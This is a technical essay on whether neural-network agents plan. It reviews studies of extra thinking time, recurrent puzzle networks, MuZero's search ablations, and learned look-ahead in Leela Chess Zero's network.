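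Sums with short carries take fewer updates. The rule has the right answer for 32% of the 256 pairs of numbers from 0 to 15 after one update, 64% after two, 88% after three, 97% after four and 100% after five. A sum like 5 + 2, where no column has two 1s, needs only one update. The sum 15 + 1 needs all five because its carry passes through every column.

The rule contains knowledge of how carries move, but this is not an internal model, because an internal model is information about how actions change an environment and there are no actions here. The rule is not searching either, since 6, 4 and 0 are unfinished sums rather than rejected candidates.

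It is easy to build an agent around an adding rule. The agent sees two numbers and earns a reward for pressing the key that shows their sum. It applies the rule once per time step and presses the key that matches a. It succeeds on 32% of the pairs if it has to act immediately, and on all of them if it has four thinking steps. Its thinking-time gain is therefore 68 percentage points, even though it never predicts what pressing a key will do.

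### Filling dead ends in a maze

Mazes are closer to Sokoban because the answer is a route. One way to solve a maze is to fill in its dead ends. Let u(x) be 1 if square x is open, and 0 if it is a wall or already filled. Then repeat this update for all squares at once:

new u(x) = 1 if u(x) = 1 and either x is the start or end, or at least two of its four neighbors are open; otherwise 0

Here is a small maze with start `S` and end `E`, where `x` marks a filled square.

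```
At the start   After 2 updates   After 6 updates
#########      #########         #########
#S  #   #      #S  # xx#         #S  #xxx#
### # ###      ### # ###         ### #x###
#       #      #xx     #         #xx     #
##### # #      ##### # #         #####x# #
#     #E#      #xx   #E#         #xxxxx#E#
#########      #########         #########
```

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that removing a dead-end square preserves the solution and can turn its neighbor into a new dead end. In a maze without loops, repeating this leaves only the route. The three side branches here are two, four and six squares long, so clearing them all takes six updates.

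A network can learn something very close to this with very few weights. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, trained a system that assigns each possible answer an "energy", a number that should be low for correct solutions. To solve a maze, it starts with every open square marked as part of the route and changes squares one at a time to lower the energy. The version for 30×30 mazes has 18 learned parameters, and each square interacts only with the squares around it. After 0.13 seconds of training on solved mazes, it solved every test maze. Its weights encode a procedure for pruning dead ends. Because such a small system can solve Sudoku and mazes, Hoover and colleagues conclude that people should be careful about using them to judge whether a reasoning method will scale.

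Dead-end filling is a borderline case of using an internal model. Like the floor-marking network described earlier, the rule has a small piece of an internal model in the wide sense, since the connections between squares determine where a walker could go. However, it does not simulate a walker, because it never represents a position, a move or the position after the move. It finds the route only by eliminating everything else, and it would work just as well for finding which pipes in a network carry water.

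In an ordinary maze, it makes no difference whether a solver reasons about connections or about moves. If the maze had one-way doors, a rule that only counts open neighbors would keep a route that goes through a door the wrong way, while a solver that predicts moves would reject it. Sokoban already has moves that can't be reversed, because a player can walk back out of a dead end but can't pull a box out of it. It therefore matters that the DRC's extension kernels encode the direction of a push and not just which squares are open.

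### From small puzzles to large ones

Research on these networks grew out of the question of whether a network trained on easy problems can solve harder ones by running for longer. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). In the simplest, the network reads a string of bits and reports, at each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. They trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones. With 9 to 11 iterations, the networks solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings, and with more iterations they solved over 90% of the longer test strings. Ordinary networks without repetition did much worse, even with hundreds of layers.

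Mazes gave a similar result. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and five extra iterations raised this to over 70%. The gains were smaller on the third task, choosing the best move in chess puzzles. Chess is a less clear case than the others because a network might choose a good move by looking ahead.

Extra iterations did not help on problems of the size used in training, nearly all of which the networks already solved. Accuracy on these problems fell by a few tenths of a percentage point. The Sokoban agents' gain likewise appears on levels harder than those they trained on. A gain that appears only on unfamiliar, harder problems is therefore not specific to planning.

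Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the networks gained only because extra iterations let information travel further. Networks without repetition but with the same reach did worse, so the repeated networks had learned something that reach alone did not provide. But on the bit-string task, they had learned a way to track whether a count was odd or even, and their outputs became correct from the beginning of the string to the end, much as the sum above becomes correct from right to left.

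### Overthinking

When these early networks ran for far longer than in training, their answers often became much worse. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called this overthinking. The network received the puzzle only once, at the start, and then kept processing its own output, so small errors could build up until it retained no information about the puzzle.

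They made two changes. The first, "recall", gives the network the original puzzle again at every iteration. The second is a training routine that runs the network for a random number of iterations, then trains it to improve on whatever state it has reached. The network therefore can't learn steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration.

The resulting networks, still trained on 32-bit strings, solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74% of 201×201 mazes. Some of the largest mazes took thousands of iterations.

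The DRC also reuses its weights and receives the board again at every tick. Its training did not include the special routine, but the agent has to continue from a different internal state at every time step, which may have a similar effect. So there is reason to expect a DRC to benefit somewhat from extra updates, whatever it computes with them.

### Path independence

Bansal and colleagues also let networks spend 50 iterations on one maze, then gave them another without resetting their internal state. Networks with recall recovered and solved the new maze. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of recovery to explain why some networks gain from extra computation. A network is path independent on a given input if it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from.

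Their two simplest examples each update a single number. The update x → x + 1 is not path independent, because the result depends on the starting number and how many steps are run, and extra steps don't bring it closer to any answer. The update x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent, because it approaches 1 from any starting number. Starting from 9, it goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and each extra step brings it closer to 1.

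To measure path independence, the researchers let a network settle on each of several inputs, swapped the resulting states between inputs, and let it settle again. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states for each input, which measures how nearly the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In one comparison on 13×13 mazes, a path-independent network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When the researchers searched for the worst possible starting states, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

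Networks with higher path-independence scores generally made better use of long runs. To test whether the link was causal, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 bit-string networks in different ways. Starting them from random states or running them for random lengths of time made them more path independent and better on harder strings, while penalizing path independence did the opposite. This is good evidence that a network's ability to use extra time depends on how its updates behave, and the bit-string task requires no planning.

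Path independence also limits the usefulness of a control proposed earlier, warming up a Sokoban agent on a different board. A path-independent puzzle network would pass this control because its old state is little help on a new maze, so it needs fresh updates there, just as a planner would. The control can show that the extra computation is specific to the level, but not that it is planning, because filling in dead ends is also specific to the level.

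### How mistakes reveal the method

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that can solve mazes hundreds of times larger than those in training has learned a general method for finding routes. They made the mazes harder in ways other than size. The network, from Bansal and colleagues, had trained only on 9×9 mazes without loops, where the start was always at a dead end.

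With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99, as long as the start had only one open neighbor and the maze had no loops. When the start could have several open neighbors, it solved only 72% of mazes, even at the original size. Accuracy also fell quickly once mazes contained loops. Running the network beyond 30 iterations didn't help on mazes with loops, because its output had stopped changing.

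On mazes with loops, the network made the same mistake as dead-end filling, which leaves loops in place because they have no dead ends. Across about 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including on mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. Unlike dead-end filling, though, the network has trouble when the starting square has several neighbors. Networks of this kind can also recover after researchers erase their internal state, which dead-end filling can't do because it never reopens a filled square. The network's method is therefore probably a more robust variant of dead-end filling with a flaw around the starting square.

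The gain from extra thinking time could not have shown which method the network used, because a method that traced routes outward from the start would also solve larger loop-free mazes with more iterations. To tell the methods apart, Knutson and colleagues had to choose mazes on which the methods give different answers.

They also found that the internal state can keep changing without changing the answer. On most mazes, this network eventually alternated between two states, both of which gave the correct route. A second network always reached a fixed point but was less accurate on the largest mazes.

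### Settling, marginal and drifting updates

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) looks more closely at when extra iterations help and when they do harm. It describes puzzle networks in terms of attractors, which are states, or small groups of states, that draw in nearby ones. On a collection of very hard Sudokus, an ordinary 64-layer network solved 2.6%, while the paper's repeated network solved over 99% when it ran from several random starting states for up to 1,024 iterations, 64 times as many as in training. Easy cases settled within five iterations, and the hardest needed far more. A network can also settle on a wrong answer, in which case more iterations won't help, but restarting from a different state might.

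In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured how trained networks' internal states change and compared this with how extra steps affected their answers. In the three main tasks, harder problems need more rounds of computation but the input stays the same size: Sudokus with more blanks, graphs with some points more edges away from the source, and additions of two 32-bit numbers with longer carries. They trained every network on easier problems with 16 steps and tested it with up to 128.

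Their main measurement, λ, is the rate at which a small difference between two internal states grows or shrinks. Each step multiplies the difference by about e^λ. The researchers call an update settling if λ is below −0.05, drifting if above 0.05, and marginal in between. With λ = −0.06, a difference shrinks by about 6% per step. With λ = 0.10, it grows by about 11% per step and is roughly five times as large after 16 steps.

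This depended largely on one part of the training objective, the "fixed-point term", which penalizes the size of the network's last update and so teaches it to stop changing its state once it has an answer. The table shows accuracy on the first difficulty level not seen in training, and the largest drop in accuracy on any level from running 128 steps instead of the best number of steps.

| Task and training | After 16 steps | Best result up to 128 steps | Largest loss from running on |
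|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, with the fixed-point term | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Sudoku, without it | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Graphs, with the fixed-point term | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Graphs, without it | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

Removing the term lowered the best result on harder Sudokus from 0.34 to 0.03 and made the network's updates drift instead of settling. The network trained without the term was already far behind after 16 steps, so it had probably learned a worse method as well as a less stable one. The graph task is a better comparison of stability because both networks did well at first, and only the one trained without the term failed to keep its correct answers in later steps.

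On additions with longer carries than in training, the accuracy of a network with a marginal update fell from 0.95 after 32 steps to 0.05 after 128. An experimenter might have concluded that the network gained from extra steps if the test stopped at 32, or that it couldn't add if the test used only 128.

Of 164 networks that had learned their tasks, 17 had settling updates, and none of these lost more than 0.004 in accuracy when run for extra steps. Accuracy fell by more than 0.1 in 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones. But a network can settle without finding the right answer. One that lacked the connections linking each Sudoku square to its row, column and box settled more strongly than the others and solved no puzzles.

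### Why a settled answer stops changing

Viakhirev and colleagues prove when it is safe to keep running a network. Let z_t be its internal state at step t, and let δ_t be the distance it moves in the next step. The remaining movement is the sum of all the steps still to come:

R_t = δ_t + δ_{t+1} + δ_{t+2} + …

The decision margin μ(z_t) is the largest distance such that every state closer than this to z_t gives the same answer. If R_t < μ(z_t), the answer can never change. The straight-line distance from z_t to any later state is at most the total length of the steps between them, which is at most R_t, so every later state stays within the margin.

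Suppose one network's state moves 0.4 in the next step and half as far in each step after that. The remaining movement is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 0.8, so a margin of 1 guarantees that the answer is final. If another network's state keeps moving 0.01 per step toward a boundary at distance 1, its answer stays the same for about 100 steps and then flips. Watching only the answers for the first 50 steps would not distinguish the two networks.

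The proof also helps to explain why harder problems take longer. If the length of the step at time u is at most Cγ^u, where γ is less than 1, the answer is final once

C γ^t / (1 − γ) < μ

With C = 1 and γ = 0.8, a margin of 1 requires 8 steps and a margin of 0.1 requires 18. This calculation does not depend on what the network computes. A network will tend to need more time on a problem that is "hard" in the sense that the network's state stays close to the boundary between two answers.

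### Four criteria for useful extra steps

Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding whether a network makes good use of extra steps:

- **R1:** On problems harder than those in training, accuracy rises when the network runs for longer than it did in training.
- **R2:** The answer takes longer to stop changing on harder problems, and the answer it stops at is correct.
- **R3:** The correct answer forms gradually. Read from the internal state at successive steps, it should move steadily up the ranking of possible answers.
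- **R4:** The answer converges, so further steps neither change it nor make it worse.

Each criterion is meant to exclude a kind of false success. A network may solve some harder problems only because it was trained on enough similar cases, but then its accuracy won't rise with more steps, so it fails R1. A network that guesses at the first step and then only becomes more confident fails R3. The second half of R2 is needed because, as the researchers point out, the internal states of almost any network keep changing for longer on harder inputs, so a longer settling time by itself "proves nothing".

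R1 was hard to meet. When the researchers trained networks on addition with only 8 steps and tested them on carries 16 columns long, just one of 25 solved more than half of the problems. The full recipe met all four criteria on Sudoku, but the gain from 0.19 to 0.34 should be read with some care, because most of the harder boards had several valid solutions and the researchers accepted any of them. They also chose the best number of steps using the test puzzles, which slightly favors the network.

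The researchers say that the four criteria are about behavior and do not establish that a network has learned a particular algorithm. The adding rule illustrates this. It isn't trained, so R1 applies only in the sense that running it longer solves sums with longer carries. In that sense it meets every criterion: harder sums take longer and come out right, the columns become correct one after another, and the finished answer doesn't change. A trained network can come close to the same timing. In one of the researchers' designs, answers to sums with a 16-column carry stopped changing after about 15 steps.

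### The same features in the Sokoban gain

The gain in Sokoban and its growth with difficulty therefore don't distinguish planning from other processes. Bush and colleagues' agent needed more thinking steps on longer corridors, but the adding rule also needs more updates for longer carries, and dead-end filling needs more for longer side branches. The plateau after about six thinking steps doesn't distinguish planning either, since any process that settles will stop improving. If it sometimes settles on wrong answers, its success rate will level off below 100%, as the agents' success rates do. Finding all three features together adds little evidence of planning, because the adding rule also has all three.

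The kind of difficulty that makes an agent need more time can help identify its method. Dead-end filling takes longer when the side branches are longer, but not when only the route itself is longer. A method that extends a route square by square takes longer when the route is longer. The FAR.AI agent needs more time on levels with longer solutions, which fits a route-extending method better than dead-end filling. This narrows down the method but doesn't show whether its steps use knowledge of what a push does.

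The puzzle networks don't show that most agents without a model would gain from a pause. Their designers often trained them specifically to benefit from extra iterations, and many still didn't. In experiments by Viakhirev and colleagues, five other designs learned the training Sudokus, but only one of them clearly improved on harder puzzles when it ran for longer.

The Sokoban gain is stronger evidence of planning if agents without a model rarely show such gains. If only 20% of non-planners gained, instead of the 60% in the earlier illustration, a gain would raise the probability of planning from 50% to 80% rather than 57%. Researchers could better estimate how often non-planners gain by training recurrent agents on tasks like the key-pressing game, where choosing the right action takes several rounds of computation but looking ahead is useless, and counting how many benefit from a pause.

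## Agents that look ahead but gain little from more time

An agent can choose its moves by predicting their consequences and still play no better, or even worse, when it gets more time. This is the opposite of the puzzle networks, which gain from extra steps without predicting what any action will do. The clearest examples of planning with little gain are agents whose designers gave them a search procedure and a learned model, because we know they plan without having to infer it from their behavior.

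### How MuZero searches

MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

s_0 = h(observations so far)

r_k, s_k = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)

p_k, v_k = f(s_k)

The function h turns what the agent has seen into an internal state. The function g takes an internal state and an imagined action a_k, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The function f takes any internal state and gives a policy and a value estimate, as the DRC's last layers do. The internal states don't have to resemble real boards or screens, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately.

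Before each real move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and moves down a tree of imagined actions, always taking the action with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this action, and P is the probability the policy gives it. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an action the search hasn't tried, MuZero uses g and f to add one new state to the tree, then updates the averages along the path. It chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each one.

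The score explains why a slightly longer search may change nothing. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the simulations consistently estimate their values as 0.5 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second move is better, but the first remains the most-tried move until the search has run about 400 simulations. If the agent plays the most-tried move, a search of 50 or 100 simulations therefore chooses the same move as the policy alone. And if the policy already gives the better move the higher probability, more search won't improve the choice.

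### More simulations in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. When they gave the trained system up to 10 seconds, about a hundred times as long, it made good use of the extra time and did as well as AlphaZero, an earlier system that searches with the actual rules.

The Atari agent trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score across the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and fell a little in much longer searches. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing directly from the policy.

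The same algorithm plays Go and Atari, and it consults an explicit model before every move in both. The thinking-time test would clearly classify it as a planner in Go, but only barely in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models are less accurate, and that by the end of training the policy has learned to choose well with little search.

### Switching off search after training

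In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the ways MuZero uses search. During training, it searches to compute better targets for the policy and to choose the moves from which it collects experience. After training, it searches to choose its moves. They turned these uses on and off in eight tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 is an untrained agent's score and 100 is full MuZero's.

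An agent that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and otherwise did not search, had a median score of 46.7. Deeper search for the targets alone raised this to 68.5, and search for collecting experience alone raised it to 66.7. With both, but still no search after training, the median was 90.3. Search during play therefore added less than 10 of the 100 points, though the amount varied a lot between tasks:

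| Task | Full MuZero | No search after training | Scaled score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100 |
| Minipacman (maze game) | 310 | 300 | 97 |
| Cheetah (simulated running) | 886 | 840 | 95 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 45,347 | 41,960 | 93 |
| Sokoban | 97% solved | 85% solved | 88 |
| Humanoid (simulated standing) | 788 | 692 | 88 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 72% won | 40% won | 56 |
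| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 | 33 |

Hamrick and colleagues single out Acrobot and Go as the only tasks that benefited strongly from search in play. The scaled scores make the Sokoban result look smaller than it is, however. Going from 85% to 97% removes four-fifths of the failures, while six thinking steps removed only about a fifth of the DRC agent's failures on medium levels. (The level sets differ, so the comparison is loose. By coincidence, MuZero's transition function for Sokoban was itself a small DRC, with three layers and one tick.)

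Part of the Sokoban gain may come from the agent choosing its moves less randomly, which was also a possible explanation in the 2019 pause test. The agent samples its moves from the policy when it doesn't search, but from the visit counts when it does, and MuZero sharpens those counts more as training goes on.

The thinking-time test gives an agent more thinking time than usual, so comparing some search with none also isn't quite the same test. Hamrick and colleagues ran the thinking-time test too, in every task except Go. They had trained the agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move and now allowed up to 625. The extra simulations helped slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman, and had no clear effect in the other four tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number.

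### Why searching longer adds so little

MuZero's training pushes its policy towards the results of its own searches. If π(a) is the share of simulations that went to action a, training lowers

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

which is smallest when the policy's probabilities p(a) equal π(a). A policy that matched the search perfectly would choose moves in the same way without running it. The model would still have shaped every decision, but it would have done so during training, as in background planning. In Go, there are too many different positions for a network to learn the result of every search, which probably leaves more for a new search to find.

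The other common explanation is that the model's errors accumulate as the search goes deeper. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time. It will get five steps in a row right about 90% of the time, but 25 in a row only about 60%. In most of these experiments, MuZero is trained on predictions only up to five steps ahead, and a longer search can go deeper.

Hamrick and colleagues tested Minipacman agents in mazes the agents had not trained on. With the learned model, rewards rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. When the search used the real game as its model, rewards rose more and began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Model errors therefore explain much, but not all, of the early drop, since performance eventually fell even with a perfect model.

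In the ordinary tasks, searching with a perfect model (the real game) for 25 to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points over the baseline. If model errors had been the agents' main limitation there, removing them should have helped much more. It is more likely, at least in those tasks, that the policy had already learned what the search would find.

The search also depends on value estimates, which can be wrong even if the model is right. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the policy, performance collapsed, even with the real game as the model. The agents' value estimates were probably poor for actions they rarely took. Sokoban has five actions. If each of the four worse ones independently had a 10% chance of looking better than the best one, the search would choose wrongly 34% of the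 time (1 − 0.9⁴). Over a 30-move solution, these errors would almost certainly ruin the level. More search can therefore make a planner worse by giving it more chances to find an overrated move.

### A controller that revises its plan too often

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent controller that uses extra computation to revise one plan instead of growing a tree. (This is a different Bansal from the one whose team studied overthinking in maze networks.) The controller relies on an existing world model, which stays fixed. The model turns an image into 192 numbers and predicts how they will change after a block of five actions.

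LePlanner drafts a plan of five such blocks, runs it through the model, measures how far each predicted state is from the goal, and uses the result to revise the whole plan. It uses the same weights for every revision, and in training it always made three. On held-out examples from a task that involves pushing a T-shaped object into position, the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan was 0.058 for the draft and fell to 0.026, 0.017 and 0.015 after the first, second and third revisions.

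When the researchers let the controller keep revising its plan, its predicted cost fell up to the fifth revision and rose from the sixth. The plan never settled, and each revision changed it by about the same amount. The controller shows the same overthinking as the early puzzle networks, even though it certainly predicts the consequences of its actions.

The problem must lie in the revisions. An inaccurate model can't explain this result, because the plans got worse by the model's own predicted cost, which the controller had learned to reduce. One possible cause is that the controller had learned a separate step size for each of its three revisions (0.55, 0.45 and 0.31) and had no trained value for later ones. The researchers measured predicted cost, not success at the task, and apparently used a version of the controller with an earlier training objective, so the finished LePlanner may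 behave somewhat differently.

That earlier objective caused another odd failure. It scored a plan mainly by how close its last state was to the goal, even when the goal was only one block away. The controller succeeded in 88% of episodes when it carried out all five blocks before planning again, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block, because each new plan put the arrival five blocks in the future again. The researchers call this "horizon-reset procrastination".

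They describe the process with a simple equation for the distance D from the goal after each new plan:

D_{n+1} = 0.579 D_n + 0.041

Each new plan removes 42% of the remaining distance but adds 0.041. The distance therefore settles at 0.041 / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.097, evidently too far to count as success in many episodes. Allowing 200 actions instead of 50 made no difference. When the researchers changed the objective to reward arriving as early as the training data showed was possible, success with constant replanning rose to 94%.

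Replanning also gives the agent new observations, so this test did not isolate the effect of thinking time. It does show that an agent can have a good enough model and plenty of computation and still waste both if it learned to use them wrongly during training.

### When rollouts pay

An agent gains more from planning when its policy can't already contain the answer. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent agent to find a goal in small mazes and return to it repeatedly. The walls and the goal changed from one maze to the next. At each step, the agent could move or run a rollout. In a rollout, it imagined a series of moves drawn from its policy, predicted where they would lead, and received the result as an input. A rollout took time the agent could have spent moving, but less time than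 a real move.

The agent learned to run rollouts where they were useful, and running more of them before setting off shortened its route to the goal. People who played the same kind of maze tended to think longer in situations where the agent ran more rollouts. The agent was more likely to take the first step of a rollout if that rollout had reached the goal, and less likely if it had not. This is better evidence of planning than the shorter route, because a network that only needed a few more updates to settle would not explain why the agent responded differently to successful and unsuccessful rollouts.

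MuZero's policy can learn the results of its searches because it trains on the same game for a long time. Jensen and colleagues' agent faces a new maze each time, so its weights can contain a general method for finding routes but not the route through that maze. A test of thinking time on familiar problems may therefore fail to detect a planner that would gain a lot from extra time on unfamiliar ones.

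### Networks that cannot use a pause

A network with no memory between time steps, such as the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban, cannot gain from extra thinking time, whatever it computes.

The ResNet still seems to have a plan. A probe on its activations predicted the directions of future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%, compared with 86% for the DRC, which was tested on harder levels. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's did not improve over the first few steps of a level, because the network computes it from scratch at each step. It did improve from the early to the middle layers. So the refinement that takes the DRC several ticks may happen within a single pass through the ResNet, and a pause can't extend it.

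This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the ResNet's plan also influences its actions, but their results for this network come only from probes. They don't report editing its activations to see whether the agent's actions change.

Researchers have made such edits in chess. Leela Chess Zero is a strong program that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. This network passes one position once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not.

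The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the square where the player's second move from the current position will land should matter before any piece has moved there. Jenner and colleagues, who call this the third move because they count the opponent's reply, tested the prediction by running the network on a slightly altered position and copying the activations for one square into its run on the original position.

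Copying the activations for the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They then looked at how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads in this type of network pass information between squares, and one head in a late layer often passes it from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Cutting that single link lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind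 of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether Leela's network predicts consequences or just stores a likely sequence of moves. Many of the network's heads follow the movement of one type of piece, such as a knight. The researchers blocked these heads from passing on information about what the piece would do after its third move. If that piece was a rook, for example, they blocked only the rook heads. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

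So the network seems to use information about how a piece moves to work out the effects of a move it has not yet made. Its input provides some of this information by marking which squares a piece could reach from each square, but the network had to learn to apply it to future positions.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

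A thinking-time test could not have found any of this, because one pass through the network has a fixed length. The full chess program does gain from longer searches, but its designers wrote that search, so it would gain even if the network did not look ahead.

### Correct look-ahead that the network overrules

Leela also shows that look-ahead can work inside a network without improving its final move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. Later layers generally play much better. Stopping one layer early gives a chess rating of about 1,670, compared with 2,268 for the whole network. But in 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the right move if stopped at an intermediate layer, yet its final choice was different.

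With 15 layers, one could sometimes pick the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In most of the puzzles, the right move was still ahead just before the network's last processing step.

They think the last layers favor safe moves too strongly. About 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move. When they adjusted the activations near the end so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The adjustment also made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, but raised the overall solve rate on an ordinary set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

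Adding enough external search also recovers the right moves in these puzzles. Whether Leela appears to gain from computation therefore depends on where the computation happens, because the last layer makes the answer worse and a tree search makes it better. The network itself looks ahead in both cases, but someone who saw only its final move would conclude that it had failed to look ahead.

### How much a missing gain counts against planning

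MuZero gives a rough idea of how often planners gain from more time than usual. Extra simulations helped in two of the seven tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tested and in Schrittwieser and colleagues' Go experiment, or three of eight. Suppose that planners in general fail to gain five times in eight, and that non-planners fail to gain 80% of the time. If the chance that an agent plans was 50% before the test, a missing gain lowers it only to

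0.625 / (0.625 + 0.8) = 44%

If non-planners fail to gain only 40% of the time, as in the first illustration of the test, the probability that an agent with no gain is a planner comes out at 61%. A missing gain would then slightly favor planning. Eight tasks with one algorithm are far too few to settle the true rates, and the figure for non-planners is a guess. But a missing gain could be strong evidence against planning only if nearly all planners gained, and the MuZero results make that unlikely. A network with no memory, such as the ResNet, never gains from extra time, whether or not it plans, so a missing gain doesn't change the probability that it plans.

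The lack of a gain from extra time would be stronger evidence against planning if the agent carries its internal state from step to step, still fails many of the test problems, and faces problems unlike those in training. Even then, the agent's normal time may be enough for its look-ahead, which researchers could check by taking computation away. MuZero's win rate in 9×9 Go falls from 72% to 40% without search, so it depends on planning there even if longer searches add nothing. In Hero, though, it scores the same with and without search, so an agent can consult a model before every move and show no sign of doing so in either test.

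## Policies that choose how long to compute

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter set the agent's thinking time. People who plan tend to slow down at hard decisions and hurry through easy ones, so an agent that does the same might seem to be better evidence of planning than one that merely benefits from a forced pause. The Sokoban agent that paces hinted at this behavior, but it could gain time only by walking in circles. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) introduces a policy that can vary its computation before every move.

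### How Looped Actor stops

The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which every part of the input can draw information from every other part. It has one block of layers and applies that block repeatedly, each time to the board x and its own internal state z:

z_{ℓ+1} = f(z_ℓ, x)

After each loop ℓ, the network computes a probability for every action. It stops at the first loop where these probabilities p_ℓ hardly differ from the previous ones:

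D(p_{ℓ−1} ‖ p_ℓ) = Σ p_{ℓ−1}(a) log [p_{ℓ−1}(a) / p_ℓ(a)] < 0.001

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. With two actions, the network stops if the probability of one changes from 50% to 52%, a divergence of 0.0008, but continues if it changes from 50% to 53%, a divergence of 0.0018. The network could use at most 16 loops in training.

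The network has no memory between time steps, so it can't gain from thinking steps, just as the ResNet can't. Extra thinking time can only come from running more loops within a step.

Looped Actor chooses its stopping time only in a loose sense. The designers set the threshold, the network has no learned part that decides when to stop, and extra loops don't reduce its reward. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, loses reward for every step it spends pacing. Looped Actor's stopping time mostly reflects when its action probabilities settled. Training can still influence the stopping time indirectly. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a stopping rule used in training also determines which loops receive a training signal, and so shapes the computation.

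### More loops when more pushes remain

On Boxoban, Looped Actor had about twice the success rate of a network with 16 separate blocks in a row. That network has 16 times as many weights and does as much computation as Looped Actor does at its limit. A network that applied a single block once learned almost nothing. Looped Actor also beat a DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had removed the memory that normally carries that network's plan from one time step to the next. The comparison with the 16-block network shows an advantage of reusing weights, but it does not test extra time, because Looped Actor never computes for longer than the 16-block network.

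The stopping times are more directly relevant to planning. In episodes the agent solved, the average number of loops rose almost steadily from about 6 with one push remaining to over 10 with 19 remaining. In failed episodes, the average had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes remaining.

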